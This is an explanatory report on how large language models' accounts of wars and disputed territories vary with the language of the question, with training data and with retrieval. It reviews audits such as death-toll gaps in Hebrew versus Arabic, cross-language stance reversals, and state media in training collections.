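# Whose perspective language models represent when they describe contested events across languages

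## How a language model turns sources in many languages into one account

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text, which lets it answer typed questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them in many languages to ask about wars, border disputes and disputed history. These questions often concern a contested event, meaning one whose facts, causes or meaning are disputed among the communities that publish about it. A chatbot usually answers with a single account, a few paragraphs long and in the language of the question. Its reader cannot easily tell whose version went into it, as they could in a library, where rival histories are separate books with named authors.

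In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), which averages survey answers from 48 markets, 10% of respondents use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use doubled in South Korea, Greece and Spain but did not grow in the United States, Britain, France or Germany. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report, puts weekly use at 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of all respondents call AI their main source of news. Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% said they do so because they want stories compiled from different outlets, and 33% because they want news translated into their preferred language. When a chatbot merges or translates stories, one community's version of an event can displace another's.

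Many more people come across AI accounts in search results than go to AI for news. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which 9% of respondents in six countries use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024, while 57% had seen AI-written answers in a search engine within the past week. According to the Reuters Institute, Google withholds its AI summaries from some searches about breaking news but shows them for background searches on the same subject. A search on why a war began is therefore more likely to bring up a summary than a search on what happened this morning. In Simon's figures for nine countries, 72% of people who use AI for news trust the answers.

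### An invented strike

In a hypothetical case, two states are at war, and a strike hits a town on their border. A hundred documents about the strike exist online, in four languages. Language A is the language of the attacking state, language B that of the attacked state, and language C a minority language of the town.

| Source language | Documents | Account of the strike |
|---|---|---|
| English | 70 | A United Nations count found at least 31 dead, 19 of them civilians; nobody has determined the target |
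| A | 20 | The strike hit a weapons depot and killed 12 fighters and no civilians |
| B | 8 | The strike hit a market and killed 40 civilians |
| C | 2 | Both armies stored weapons in the market, and both are to blame |

The source language is the language of a document used to produce the answer, and the query language is the language of the user's question. English here is a high-resource language, meaning it has a large amount of digital text, and C is a low-resource language, with very little. The residents' two documents are easy to miss among a hundred, but they contain the only version in which the depot and the market are the same place, which would explain why the other two sides described the target so differently.

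The example simplifies by giving each language a single version of events. In reality, members of the same community disagree, and exiles, dissidents and foreign correspondents publish in languages other than their own side's. A document's language is therefore only a clue to its viewpoint. Here, a viewpoint means a distinct position that an identifiable group holds on what happened, why, or who is responsible.

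### Disagreements over facts, blame and names

The accounts of the strike disagree partly about facts, such as how many people died, how many of them were civilians, and what stood at the point of impact. Evidence could in principle settle these questions, and it already narrows the possible answers. A count of "at least 31" dead rules out a total of 12 but not a total of 40. Subtracting the 19 civilians from the 31 dead leaves 12, which is also the number of fighters in the A-language account. A hurried writer could therefore wrongly reconcile the two counts by combining them into an account that no source gives.

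A more accurate count cannot settle a dispute over cause or blame, because the two sides may agree on every date and troop movement and still disagree. To test chatbots, Chupilkin (2026) wrote ten pairs of opposed statements about Russia's war in Ukraine for *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, and two of the pairs concern such disputes. In the pair on motives, Russia invaded either primarily out of concern for its security or primarily out of ambition to dominate Ukraine, so a respondent has to choose. In the pair on responsibility, one statement assigns a substantial share to NATO's expansion and the other to Russia's expansionist foreign policy, so a person can consistently accept both and still argue about the proportions.

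Names and descriptions can also favor one side. Chupilkin's pair on the people of Russian-controlled areas is about whether "remaining under Russian control" or "returning to Ukrainian control" serves them better. Both phrases refer to the same territory, but "returning" implies a rightful owner and "remaining" implies a settled state of affairs. This is framing, the choice of words, emphasis and context that presents the same facts in a particular light. An answer about the invented town could give every death toll correctly and still favor one side by using "the depot" throughout.

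Real questions often mix the three. Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, built a test from questions about 251 disputed territories, among them Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims. The answer to "Which country does Ceuta belong to?" depends, as they point out, on the perspective of whoever gives it, even though the question is worded as if it had one right answer. The word "belong" covers both who governs the city today, which is a fact, and who ought to govern it, which is a judgement about history and law.

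### Four points at which a language gains or loses influence

**Training text.** During training, a model processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The result is mostly a set of tendencies, with no catalogue of who wrote what, so a claim that appears often gains strength whoever makes it. If the invented documents were training text, the A-language ones would make "depot" a more likely continuation of "the strike hit a", and the B-language ones would do the same for "market".

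The mix of languages in that text therefore matters. Most of the text comes from the web, chiefly from Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of research on searching across languages. Common Crawl's maintainers acknowledge that English is overrepresented in the archive, and in 2024 they began asking speakers of other languages to submit web addresses. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 Common Crawl documents and found 43.0% in English, 9.8% in Russian and 6.4% in German. To estimate the mix of languages that several models had trained on, they then had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and identified the language of each passage. This method assumes that a model's unprompted output resembles its training text.

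| | English | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | 9.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta), estimate | 92.3% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 3 (Google), estimate | 74.9% | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba), estimate | 73.4% | 0.6% | 22.8% |

These estimates suggest that English dominates models' training text more because of what developers choose to keep and add than because of the web's tilt towards English. Russian falls from about a tenth of the archive to around one percent of a model's text or less. The method has been checked only loosely. For Llama 2, an older Meta model whose language mix Meta published, the estimated and true rankings of languages correlated at 0.77 to 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. A correlation between rankings supports the claim that English dominates, but it doesn't confirm the exact percentages.

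Even this much is guesswork for the leading commercial models. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers to publish a summary of their training content, but *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by Open Future, documents that OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in 2025 with only very brief descriptions. The AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for which the lab could find no summary.

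A large English share need not make a model worse at other languages. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained small models on 30 languages and varied the English share of the training data from 0 to 100%. The models' predictions of text in the other languages stayed roughly as good until English reached about 40%, and adding English without removing anything else did not make them worse. But a model can write faultless sentences in language B and still have learned nearly everything it knows about the town from English, so these results don't show whose account of a war it has absorbed.

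**Query language.** The language of the user's question is part of the context from which the model continues. When the question is in B, the model draws on associations it formed partly from B-language text. Chupilkin put the same statements to three models in 112 languages, and the balance of their agreement shifted with the language. He proposes that warring parties spread their narratives through text in many languages, developers train on that text, and the models reproduce the narratives unevenly. This explanation would link the effect of query language to the previous step. It is plausible but unproven, because he did not trace any narrative through training data.

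A language model's training text ends at a certain date, so the model has no information about later events, such as a strike last week. Many chatbots therefore search for documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search system compares the question with a collection of documents and returns the few that match best. In the tests by Li and colleagues, these were ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The model then receives the paragraphs along with the question and writes an answer using both the paragraphs and what it learned in training.

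Someone has to decide which languages the search covers. Li and colleagues set up versions that search in the query language alone, English alone, the query language plus English, or those two plus every other language relevant to the dispute. For Ceuta, the last version covers Spanish, Arabic and English. They also added a deliberately difficult version that returns only documents in a language the user did not use. Suppose a resident of the attacked state asks in B about the hypothetical strike. A search in B alone finds reports that the strike hit a market and killed 40 civilians. A search in English alone finds the United Nations count and reports that the target is undetermined. Neither search finds the residents' version, so the model can include it only if it learned it in training.

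In the last step, synthesis, the model writes one account from several sources that do not fully agree. Even with all hundred documents, it has to choose which death toll opens the answer and which comes in a subordinate clause, what to call the place, and whether to say who made each claim. It often has to translate as well. For example, it might write "A strike on a weapons depot killed at least 31 people." The count comes from the United Nations and the target from A-language reports, but the sentence doesn't show that it combines them, and no single source in the set supports all of it. The model could instead write "At least 31 people died, according to the United Nations; reports from the two states disagree on whether the strike hit a depot or a market." This version draws on the same set of sources but attributes the count and shows the disagreement over the target, although it also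 leaves out the residents.

Sources in a small language can lose influence at all four points, and the losses add up. But they can also regain some influence, because a question in C may retrieve the two C-language documents that a question in English would never reach. A system that searches in every relevant language may find them whatever language the user speaks.

### Consistency and coverage

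Researchers can measure two properties of a model's answers, cross-lingual consistency and viewpoint coverage. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Li and colleagues measure it by asking one question in the languages of all the parties to a dispute and counting how often the answers match. Viewpoint coverage is the share of viewpoints from an agreed list, called the reference set, that an answer includes. An answer that includes two of the four viewpoints on a list has a coverage of one half.

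Consistency and coverage don't guarantee each other. A model that told everyone, in every language, that the strike hit a depot and killed 12 fighters would be perfectly consistent, but it would have adopted the attacker's version. A model that gave readers of each language the account in their own press would score badly on consistency, and although every viewpoint would appear somewhere in its output, no reader would see more than one. Coverage also depends on who compiled the list of viewpoints. If the compilers read English, A and B but not C, an answer can get full marks without mentioning that some people in the town blame both armies.

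## How answers change with the language of the question

To isolate the effect of the query language, a researcher asks the same model the same question in different languages, with the same settings and a new conversation each time. The answers can differ in facts, such as the death toll, or in verdict, siding with Greece in one language and Turkey in the other. Even when they agree on both, they can differ in emphasis, with one mentioning dead children and the other terrorists. A reader can look up a death toll, but cannot tell from a single answer what a version in another language would have added.

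### Airstrike deaths in four languages

*How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025) is an early audit of how answers vary by language. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, how many people had died in particular airstrikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes. They drew the strikes at random from a database of violent events and identified each by date and place, such as the Nuseirat refugee camp on August 21, 2014. GPT-3.5 also translated the questions and answers, and native speakers checked a sample. In both conflicts the model gave lower death tolls in the attacker's language, on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish.

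In the preprint, posted under the same title, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) report 27% for the two conflicts together. They don't explain the change in either version, but the samples differ in size. They asked about 10 strikes in each conflict, ten times per language, for the preprint, and about 50 strikes, fifty times, for the journal article. Both headline figures have an uncertainty of 11 percentage points, so they are compatible.

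According to one of its notes, the article calculates its percentage by dividing the difference between the two tolls by their mean. In the invented strike, the A-language toll of 12 is 70% lower than the B-language toll of 40 in the usual sense, but the difference of 28 divided by the mean of 26 gives 108%. For a single strike, 34% on this measure corresponds to a Hebrew toll about 29% below the Arabic one. The preprint describes the calculation in almost the same words but gives no formula, so it is unclear whether a change of method contributed to the rise.

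Steinert and Kazenwadel looked up Arabic news reports from the days after each Israeli strike and found that the reported tolls matched those in the conflict database, which draws largely on international media. GPT-3.5 gave higher tolls than the Arabic press in both languages, and its Arabic answers were further off than its Hebrew ones. This suggests that the Hebrew answers did not play the deaths down. Steinert and Kazenwadel's explanation is that the model failed to connect a strike with its own death toll and supplied a number from a better-known, deadlier attack, or a running total for a whole campaign.

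Sometimes the model gave no death toll because it denied the strike or described a different event. Among the preprint's 100 answers per language, this happened 29 times in Hebrew and 5 times in Arabic, and 38 times in Turkish and never in Kurdish. Some of the Turkish answers described 13 Turkish captives whom the PKK, a Kurdish armed group, killed in a cave in 2021, so a user who asked about the victims of a Turkish strike would have read about Turkish victims instead. The averages leave such answers out, and counting them as zero deaths would raise the gap above 50%. Press coverage may well be part of the cause, since the two researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes.

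The researchers also asked open-ended questions about what had happened in each strike. The Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. This difference in emphasis could remain even if a newer model got every number right.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but a smaller check on GPT-4, with ten strikes per conflict, suggested the same pattern, although GPT-4 denied fewer strikes and gave fewer exact numbers. The choice of conflicts is still useful for interpreting later work because Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish. If the model gave lower tolls in whichever language had less text, it should have given lower tolls in Kurdish than in Turkish, but it did the opposite.

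### One war in 112 languages

In September 2026 Chupilkin tested three much newer models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on his ten pairs of statements about the war in Ukraine. Each model rated each of the twenty statements ten times in each of 112 languages, which makes 3 × 112 × 20 × 10 = 67,200 scores. For every language he then calculated a balance:

balance = average agreement with the ten pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the ten pro-Ukrainian statements

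The balance can range from −100 to 100, and a negative balance means that the model leans towards Ukraine. For example, a model that gives the pro-Russian statements an average of 20 and the pro-Ukrainian ones 70 has a balance of −50. Because the balance is the difference between the two averages, it doesn't change if a model agrees more readily with everything in some language, which raises both averages by the same amount.

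| Query language | Balance, average of three models |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango | −27.31 |

The balance is negative in all 112 languages, meaning the models lean towards Ukraine even when asked in Russian, though less strongly. The two extremes are Ukrainian and Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

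The 25.52-point gap between Ukrainian and Russian on these statements arises mostly because the Ukrainian balance is unusual. Chupilkin gave each of 197 countries and territories the average balance of its official languages. The mean of these country scores is −47.92, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 4.72. The Russian balance is about three points from that mean, while the Ukrainian balance is more than 22 points from it, or nearly five standard deviations.

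Chupilkin next compared the country scores with the views and actions of each country's public and government. In the table, a correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 would mean none.

| Compared with the balance | Countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the public with a favorable view of Russia, 2024 | 35 | 0.569 |
| Failure to support Ukraine in six UN votes, 2022–2023 | 183 | 0.384 |
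| Aid to Ukraine relative to the size of the donor's economy | 41 | −0.707 |

In countries whose official languages produce relatively Russia-leaning scores, the public tends to like Russia more, and the government tends to give Ukraine less aid and support it less often in UN votes. Based on the squared correlations, the scores share about a third of their variation with public opinion, half with aid and only 15% with the UN votes. Chupilkin's 95% interval for the opinion correlation runs from 0.441 to 0.623, but it treats the 35 countries as fixed and covers only the uncertainty from the statements and the repeated answers. A conventional interval would run from about 0.29 to 0.76.

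Several checks support the pattern. Dropping any one pair of statements hardly changes the ranking of countries, and the three relationships have the same direction in all three models. Many countries share a language and therefore a score, so counting the same answers repeatedly could inflate the evidence. But the correlations became slightly stronger when Chupilkin merged countries with identical sets of languages.

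His test differs from ordinary use, in which people ask a chatbot why the war began and rarely ask it to rate a sentence from 0 to 100. A ten-point shift in a rating might show up in a written answer as a different opening sentence, or not at all.

### Poor comprehension as a rival explanation

Sango has very little digital text, so poor comprehension could be mistaken for sympathy for Russia in its score. A model that does not understand a statement may rate it near the middle of the scale. If it did so for every statement, both averages would be near 50 and the balance would be near 0. Every language's balance is negative, so a balance of 0 would look more favorable to Russia than any of them.

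The effect could be large. If the model with averages of 20 and 70 fails to understand 40% of the statements on each side in some language, and rates those at 50, its pro-Russian average rises to 32 and its pro-Ukrainian average falls to 62. The balance moves from −50 to −30, even though the model's ratings of the statements it understands haven't changed.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) compared models on seven language tasks and found that every model did better in English than on average across 14 African languages. Ratings can also change with the language on questions unrelated to politics. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), models played employees answering a questionnaire about performance at work, and switching between Lithuanian and English moved the average item score by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. *AIPsychoBench*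 (2025) reports scores about 9% higher in Japanese and Chinese than in English on one part of a perfectionism test. These two studies don't measure comprehension, but they show that a rating can change with the language for reasons unrelated to any view about a contested event.

Chupilkin does not rule out this explanation, because his checks vary the statements, models and countries but don't measure how well a model understood each language. Agreement among the three models doesn't rule it out either, because all three had little text to learn from in the same languages. Software both translated the statements and checked the translations. Nobody independently confirmed that the translations kept the original meaning, and a change in meaning is more likely in Sango than in Swedish.

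The Central African Republic shows how much a country's score can depend on one such language. Its score of −38.25 is the most Russia-leaning of all, and Chupilkin cites UN experts' reports that Russian private military and security personnel have supported its armed forces. Its official languages are French and Sango. If its score is the plain average of the two languages' scores, the French score must be about −49, close to the mean for all countries. Sango, the language in which poor comprehension is most likely, would then be the only reason the country ranks as the most Russia-leaning.

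The rival explanation fits the other results poorly. Russian is one of the most common languages in Common Crawl, so there is no obvious reason for models to understand it worse than Ukrainian, yet the two are 25 points apart. Answers in Mandarin lean more towards Russia than answers in Swedish, even though Mandarin has far more text. Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia have small national languages, which should pull their scores towards zero under this explanation, but they are the most pro-Ukrainian after Ukraine itself. The strongest of the three correlations, with aid, is also based on donor countries, most of which have well-resourced languages.

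Poor comprehension is therefore a weak explanation for the differences within Europe, but a plausible one for the low-resource languages of Africa and Asia. The correlation with UN votes is the finding it could most easily explain, because that correlation covers nearly every country. If governments in poorer countries abstained more often, and their official languages also had less digital text, the correlation would appear even if no narrative had reached the models.

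Researchers could separate the two by adding control pairs of statements, one plainly true and one plainly false, and comparing how far apart a model rates them in each language. Where the gap shrinks, the model understands the language less well, and the balance on the war needs correcting by a similar proportion. Researchers could also choose a dispute on which the models lean towards Russia's position in English. Poor comprehension would then make answers in low-resource languages look more hostile to Russia.

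### When the model changes sides

The balance of a model's answers can shift considerably without the model changing sides. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, used a coarser measure that records only which side an answer takes. They asked nine models about 24 political issues, including the Kashmir dispute, Chinese rule in Tibet and the Aegean islands that Greece and Turkey contest. They asked each question in three wordings and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Another language model classified the answers, and people who checked 60 of its labels found 58 correct.

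Alali and colleagues report that stances reversed between languages in 36.7% of cases, but those cases cover only a small part of their study. Only seven issues involved countries with different languages, so that the same question could be asked in each side's language, and two of the nine models could not answer the translated questions at all. That leaves 49 combinations of issue and model, and 18 of 49 is 36.7%. Alali and colleagues do not state this denominator, but their total of 525 translated answers also fits seven models. They use the full 216 combinations for a separate result, that the stance held under every prompting method in 118 of them. Applying the 36.7% to all 216 would give 79 reversals instead of 18.

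In one reversal, GPT-4o-mini sided with Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek and with Turkey when asked in Turkish. But when asked who is justified in the Russia–Ukraine war, all seven models sided with Ukraine in both Russian and Ukrainian. This agrees with Chupilkin's finding that the language affects how strongly a model favors a side but not which side it favors. The result calls for some caution because the translations may not match. Alali and colleagues print one version of this question in each language, and the Ukrainian asks whose side is justified, while the Russian omits that word and asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict.

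In the same study, the language of the question seemed to matter about as much as a one-sentence argument for the opposing side. Translating the question changed the seven models' English stance 30 times out of a possible 126, while adding the argument changed it 27 times out of 168. Translation had a somewhat higher rate, but it also had more chances to change the stance, because on an issue with two languages, a change in either one was enough to count.

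### How much a model varies by itself

Some apparent effects of language are due to chance. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in the same language. Suppose a model accepts a historical claim 90% of the time in both Romanian and Hungarian. A researcher who asks once in each language has an 18% chance of getting answers that disagree, even though the language has no effect.

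*A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) tested 13 models on 14 disputed statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. Each statement required a yes or no answer, and the test was run four times. Models gave the same answer in all four runs in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. In the remaining cases, a model contradicted itself even though the statement and the language were the same.

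Some differences between languages were well above this level. One statement was that Transylvania, which passed from Hungary to Romania after the First World War, had a predominantly Romanian population in 1918. Answers in Hungarian matched the most common answer across all models and languages only 38% of the time. Answers in all four languages nearly agreed on two other statements: that the Romanian lands had to varying degrees been part of the Ottoman Empire, and that Romania's wartime government was responsible for crimes in the Holocaust. This pattern fits the idea that language matters mainly where national histories conflict.

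The largest gap is harder to interpret. In Russian, only 15% of answers matched the consensus on whether communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable". Cocu and colleagues attribute this to a different narrative in the training data. It may also be partly due to the word "irrefutable", whose strength can easily change in translation.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026), a study of Taiwan, did not measure the variation. Ko put ten questions to 17 models in English and in the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan, marked each answer as a pass or a fail, and reports language bias in 15 of the models. But the published scores show a difference in only 12, and in seven of those the difference is a single question. The other five did equally well in both languages and were completely consistent from question to question.

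Ko finds a statistically significant difference for only one model, DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. It passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English. Ko's test gives a probability of 0.046 for a split at least that uneven arising by chance, but the test is an approximation meant for larger counts. The exact probability is 0.125, the chance that four coin tosses all land the same way. Ko also suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tuned their models to spread Beijing's position in English, but acknowledges that this is speculative. The evidence for this is DeepSeek Chat and two models whose Chinese and English scores differ by one question each, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did slightly better in English.

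The scores measure agreement with one party to the dispute. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided phrases such as "province of China". An answer could fail for setting out both governments' claims without endorsing either, or for quoting Beijing's wording, even if it attributed the words to Beijing. Waight and colleagues provide a larger body of evidence on Chinese and English. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese answer in their tests was more favorable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one in 68.8% to 88.2% of comparisons, depending on the model.

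### Who built the model

Ko's results differ much more between developers than between languages. GPT-5.2 passed all ten questions in both languages, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either. The stance study shows a similar pattern. Asked in English, DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China, while most of the other models opposed it.

*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (Kim and Kim, 2025) separates the influence of the query language from that of the language a model was mainly built for. The study tested GPT-4 and four models built mainly for Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, questioning each model in all four languages. The query language had the stronger influence on the first set of 70 questions, which asked for facts about "your country", such as its international dialing code. When Meta's Llama 3 was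 asked in Korean, human evaluators matched 43% of its answers to South Korea and 16% to the United States. But "your country" can reasonably be read as the user's country, so this result is weak evidence about how models describe contested events.

Their second set concerned four disputes, including the islets that Korea calls Dokdo and Japan calls Takeshima, and the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which Korea and China each claim as part of its history. The model's origin mattered more on these questions. In the three disputes that involve Korea, answers from the Korean model, Bllossom, sided with Korea no more often in Korean (7 of 12) than in Chinese (8), Japanese (7) or English (9).

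The Chinese model, Qwen1.5, did change its answers with the language. On Goguryeo, it took China's side in three of four answers in Chinese and three of four in Korean, but Korea's side in three of four in Japanese. Chance could explain much of this, because the models were small and now dated, and each answered each question only once. Kim and Kim also note that their question set is narrow compared with BorderLines, a larger collection of questions on disputed territories. Still, their results count against the simple rule that a model sides with whoever speaks the language of the question. Another recent audit, *Same question, different history* (2026), tests that rule on rival national claims to inventions.

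The form of the question also affected the answers. When Kim and Kim asked openly what a model thought of a dispute, it often declined to take a side, but when they made it choose between two countries, it usually picked one. Alali and colleagues also offered two sides in many of their questions, and Cocu and colleagues allowed only yes or no. Such tests reveal a preference that an open-ended answer might hide, but they probably exaggerate how often an ordinary user would see a reversal.

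### Facts, verdicts and omissions in written answers

Audits of written answers are closer to what users see. For *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses failed. A failure could be a false claim or no answer, so the failure rate does not measure how often users would have read something false.

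Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* reports more detailed comparisons from 23 audits dated September 22 to 26, 2026. In each audit, current models answered one question about elections, wars or foreign influence in several languages, usually in three rounds. Policy Genome checks separately whether an answer is correct and whether it changes with the language. The organization also sells audits. Its website invites readers to commission one, and the announcement of its event *Auditing AI in Conflict* offered institutions custom versions. Because this gives it a commercial interest in finding differences, readers have reason to look at the answers themselves, which Policy Genome publishes.

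In an audit by Policy Genome, a model's account of whether an event had happened changed with the language of the question. A court annulled Romania's presidential election in December 2024 after the first round. Policy Genome asked Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus why, with web search off. The model's Russian answers accepted that the court had annulled the vote, but two of its three answers in English, and two of three in Romanian, said that no annulment had taken place. When Policy Genome worded a question about the same election differently, the English answers confirmed the annulment in all three rounds. The model evidently had the fact available in English, and the wording affected whether the model stated it, so the first result doesn't show that Russian gives this model better information.

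When asked whether National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party in France, is pro-Russian, Grok 4.6 began its answer with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French in all five rounds. Both versions gave similar facts, including the party's ties to Russia, but they used "pro-Russian" in different senses. In French it meant something close to acting for the Kremlin, while in Ukrainian a record of ties and sympathetic positions was enough. Both answers could pass a fact-check, but readers who stopped at the first word would come away with opposite beliefs.

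The third case is an omission. When asked in English, Russian and German about Russian interference in French presidential elections, GPT-5.6 Sol described attacks on likely candidates for 2027. Its answers in French, the language of the voters concerned, left out these attacks in all three rounds, although they still described Russian interference in general. The question named no election year, and Policy Genome acknowledges that this may explain part of the difference. Nothing in the French answers was false, so someone who checked only their accuracy would have missed the omission.

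Web search was on in that last audit, so the difference may come from the sources as well as from the model. Across the audits with search, Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the saved search results for 14 of 98 Russian answers and for none of the 98 matching English ones. A source's appearance in those results does not establish that a model used it. Search was off in the Romanian case, which makes it a cleaner test of the model alone.

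Policy Genome also reports questions on which the language made no difference. Seven models gave answers with the same meaning in every language when asked two politically charged questions, whether the US president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections and whether non-citizens vote in numbers large enough to change federal results. This may be because the two sides of each argument are mostly Americans writing in English, so changing the query language doesn't make the model draw on one side's text more than the other's. If that guess is right, language should have larger effects in disputes where each side publishes in its own language. The 23 audits can't show how often language changes the answers in either kind of dispute, because Policy Genome chose the questions instead of sampling at random from those people ask.

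## How training text carries one community's account into the model

A language model learns each language from documents that speakers of that language mostly wrote for one another. If those documents describe the same war differently, one model can learn several accounts of it. Wikipedia is a convenient place to look for such differences because its articles on one event are easy to pair across languages. Every edition also has a neutral point of view policy, so any differences between the articles exist despite that policy.

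### The same battles in 20 Wikipedias

In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) compared 16,058 articles in 20 languages on 2,542 battles from wars since 1900. Software translated the articles into English and extracted who did what to whom. The researchers then used a list of more than 1,700 verbs to score the participants on power, agency (acting on purpose and affecting events) and sentiment. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack scores higher than Alice on power and agency. For each battle, they compared the side that uses the article's language with its enemy.

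Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles portrayed their own side as having more power and agency than the enemy, and English articles portrayed their own side as having more agency. Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese articles portrayed the enemy as having more of both. In the other 13 languages, no difference was statistically significant.

Part of this difference reflects who won. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles and the Arabic side 31%, and an accurate account of a defeat has to describe the winner as more powerful. Across the 20 languages, the correlation between a side's win rate and its advantage in power is 0.95. But differences remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara adjusted for the outcome of each battle. Winning instead of losing raised a side's advantage in power by 0.28 points. Writing in Japanese instead of English raised it by 0.34, and writing in Arabic lowered it by 0.26, so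 the language of an article mattered about as much as the result of the battle.

Descriptions of a battle were similar across language editions whose countries took no part in it, scoring 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale where 1 means an identical structure. This suggests that editions diverge mainly when their own community fought. But the calculation excluded every pair in which either language's side had fought, so there is no comparable figure for participants.

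Articles can also rely on different historians. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the 1330 Battle of Posada between Hungary and Wallachia, a principality that later became part of Romania. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. A language model classified each citation by the side it supported, and people who checked samples mostly agreed with the classifications.

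| Wikipedia edition | Supports the Romanian account | Supports the Hungarian account | Neutral or contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| Hungarian | 23.1% | 25.0% | 51.9% |
| English | 31.8% | 0% | 68.2% |

Romanian historians write in Romanian and Hungarian historians in Hungarian, which explains some of the separation. It does not explain why the Hungarian edition cites the two sides about equally while the Romanian edition does not. The English edition leans towards Romania, so a model that relied on English would not get a neutral account of this battle.

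Third, Wikipedia editions differ in what they leave out. In 1940 the Soviet Union took Bessarabia, a region now mostly in Moldova, from Romania. Creanga and colleagues scored versions of the Romanian and Russian articles on the annexation from 2005 to 2024 and found that the Russian ones barely mentioned Soviet deportations until 2024. A model trained on an older copy of Russian Wikipedia would have learned from it about the annexation but almost nothing about the deportations. A language model produced the scores, and they cover only two articles, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

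### State media in the training text

Wikipedia's volunteers can correct one another, but a government that controls the press can keep rival accounts from appearing. It can also publish far more text than the volunteers do. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public training collections drawn from Common Crawl, and found 118 million articles from state media in 114 languages. They define state media broadly, including editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled ones such as Russia's RT.

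| Language | Share of all pages that come from state media |
|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% |
| Russian | 1.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% |

Russian and Chinese have many state media pages, but they also have a great deal of other text. In a low-resource language, a few outlets can supply much of what a model learns from, so the effect on its accounts of events depends on which outlets they are. All the Norwegian state media pages come from independent broadcasters, while about 60% of the Uyghur and Belarusian ones come from government-controlled outlets. The controlling government may not be the one the language's speakers live under, because the category includes United States foreign broadcasters such as Voice of America and Radio Free Asia.

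State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, but the share of those pages that came from government-controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the last part of the rise to independent publishers that blocked the programs that collect web pages. This kept the publishers' work from AI developers and left controlled outlets with a larger share of the remaining pages.

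Counting an outlet's own pages misses every copy of its articles elsewhere. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the wording itself. Across six studies, they traced Chinese state-controlled text from a training collection to commercial chatbots' answers, then looked for the same pattern in other countries.

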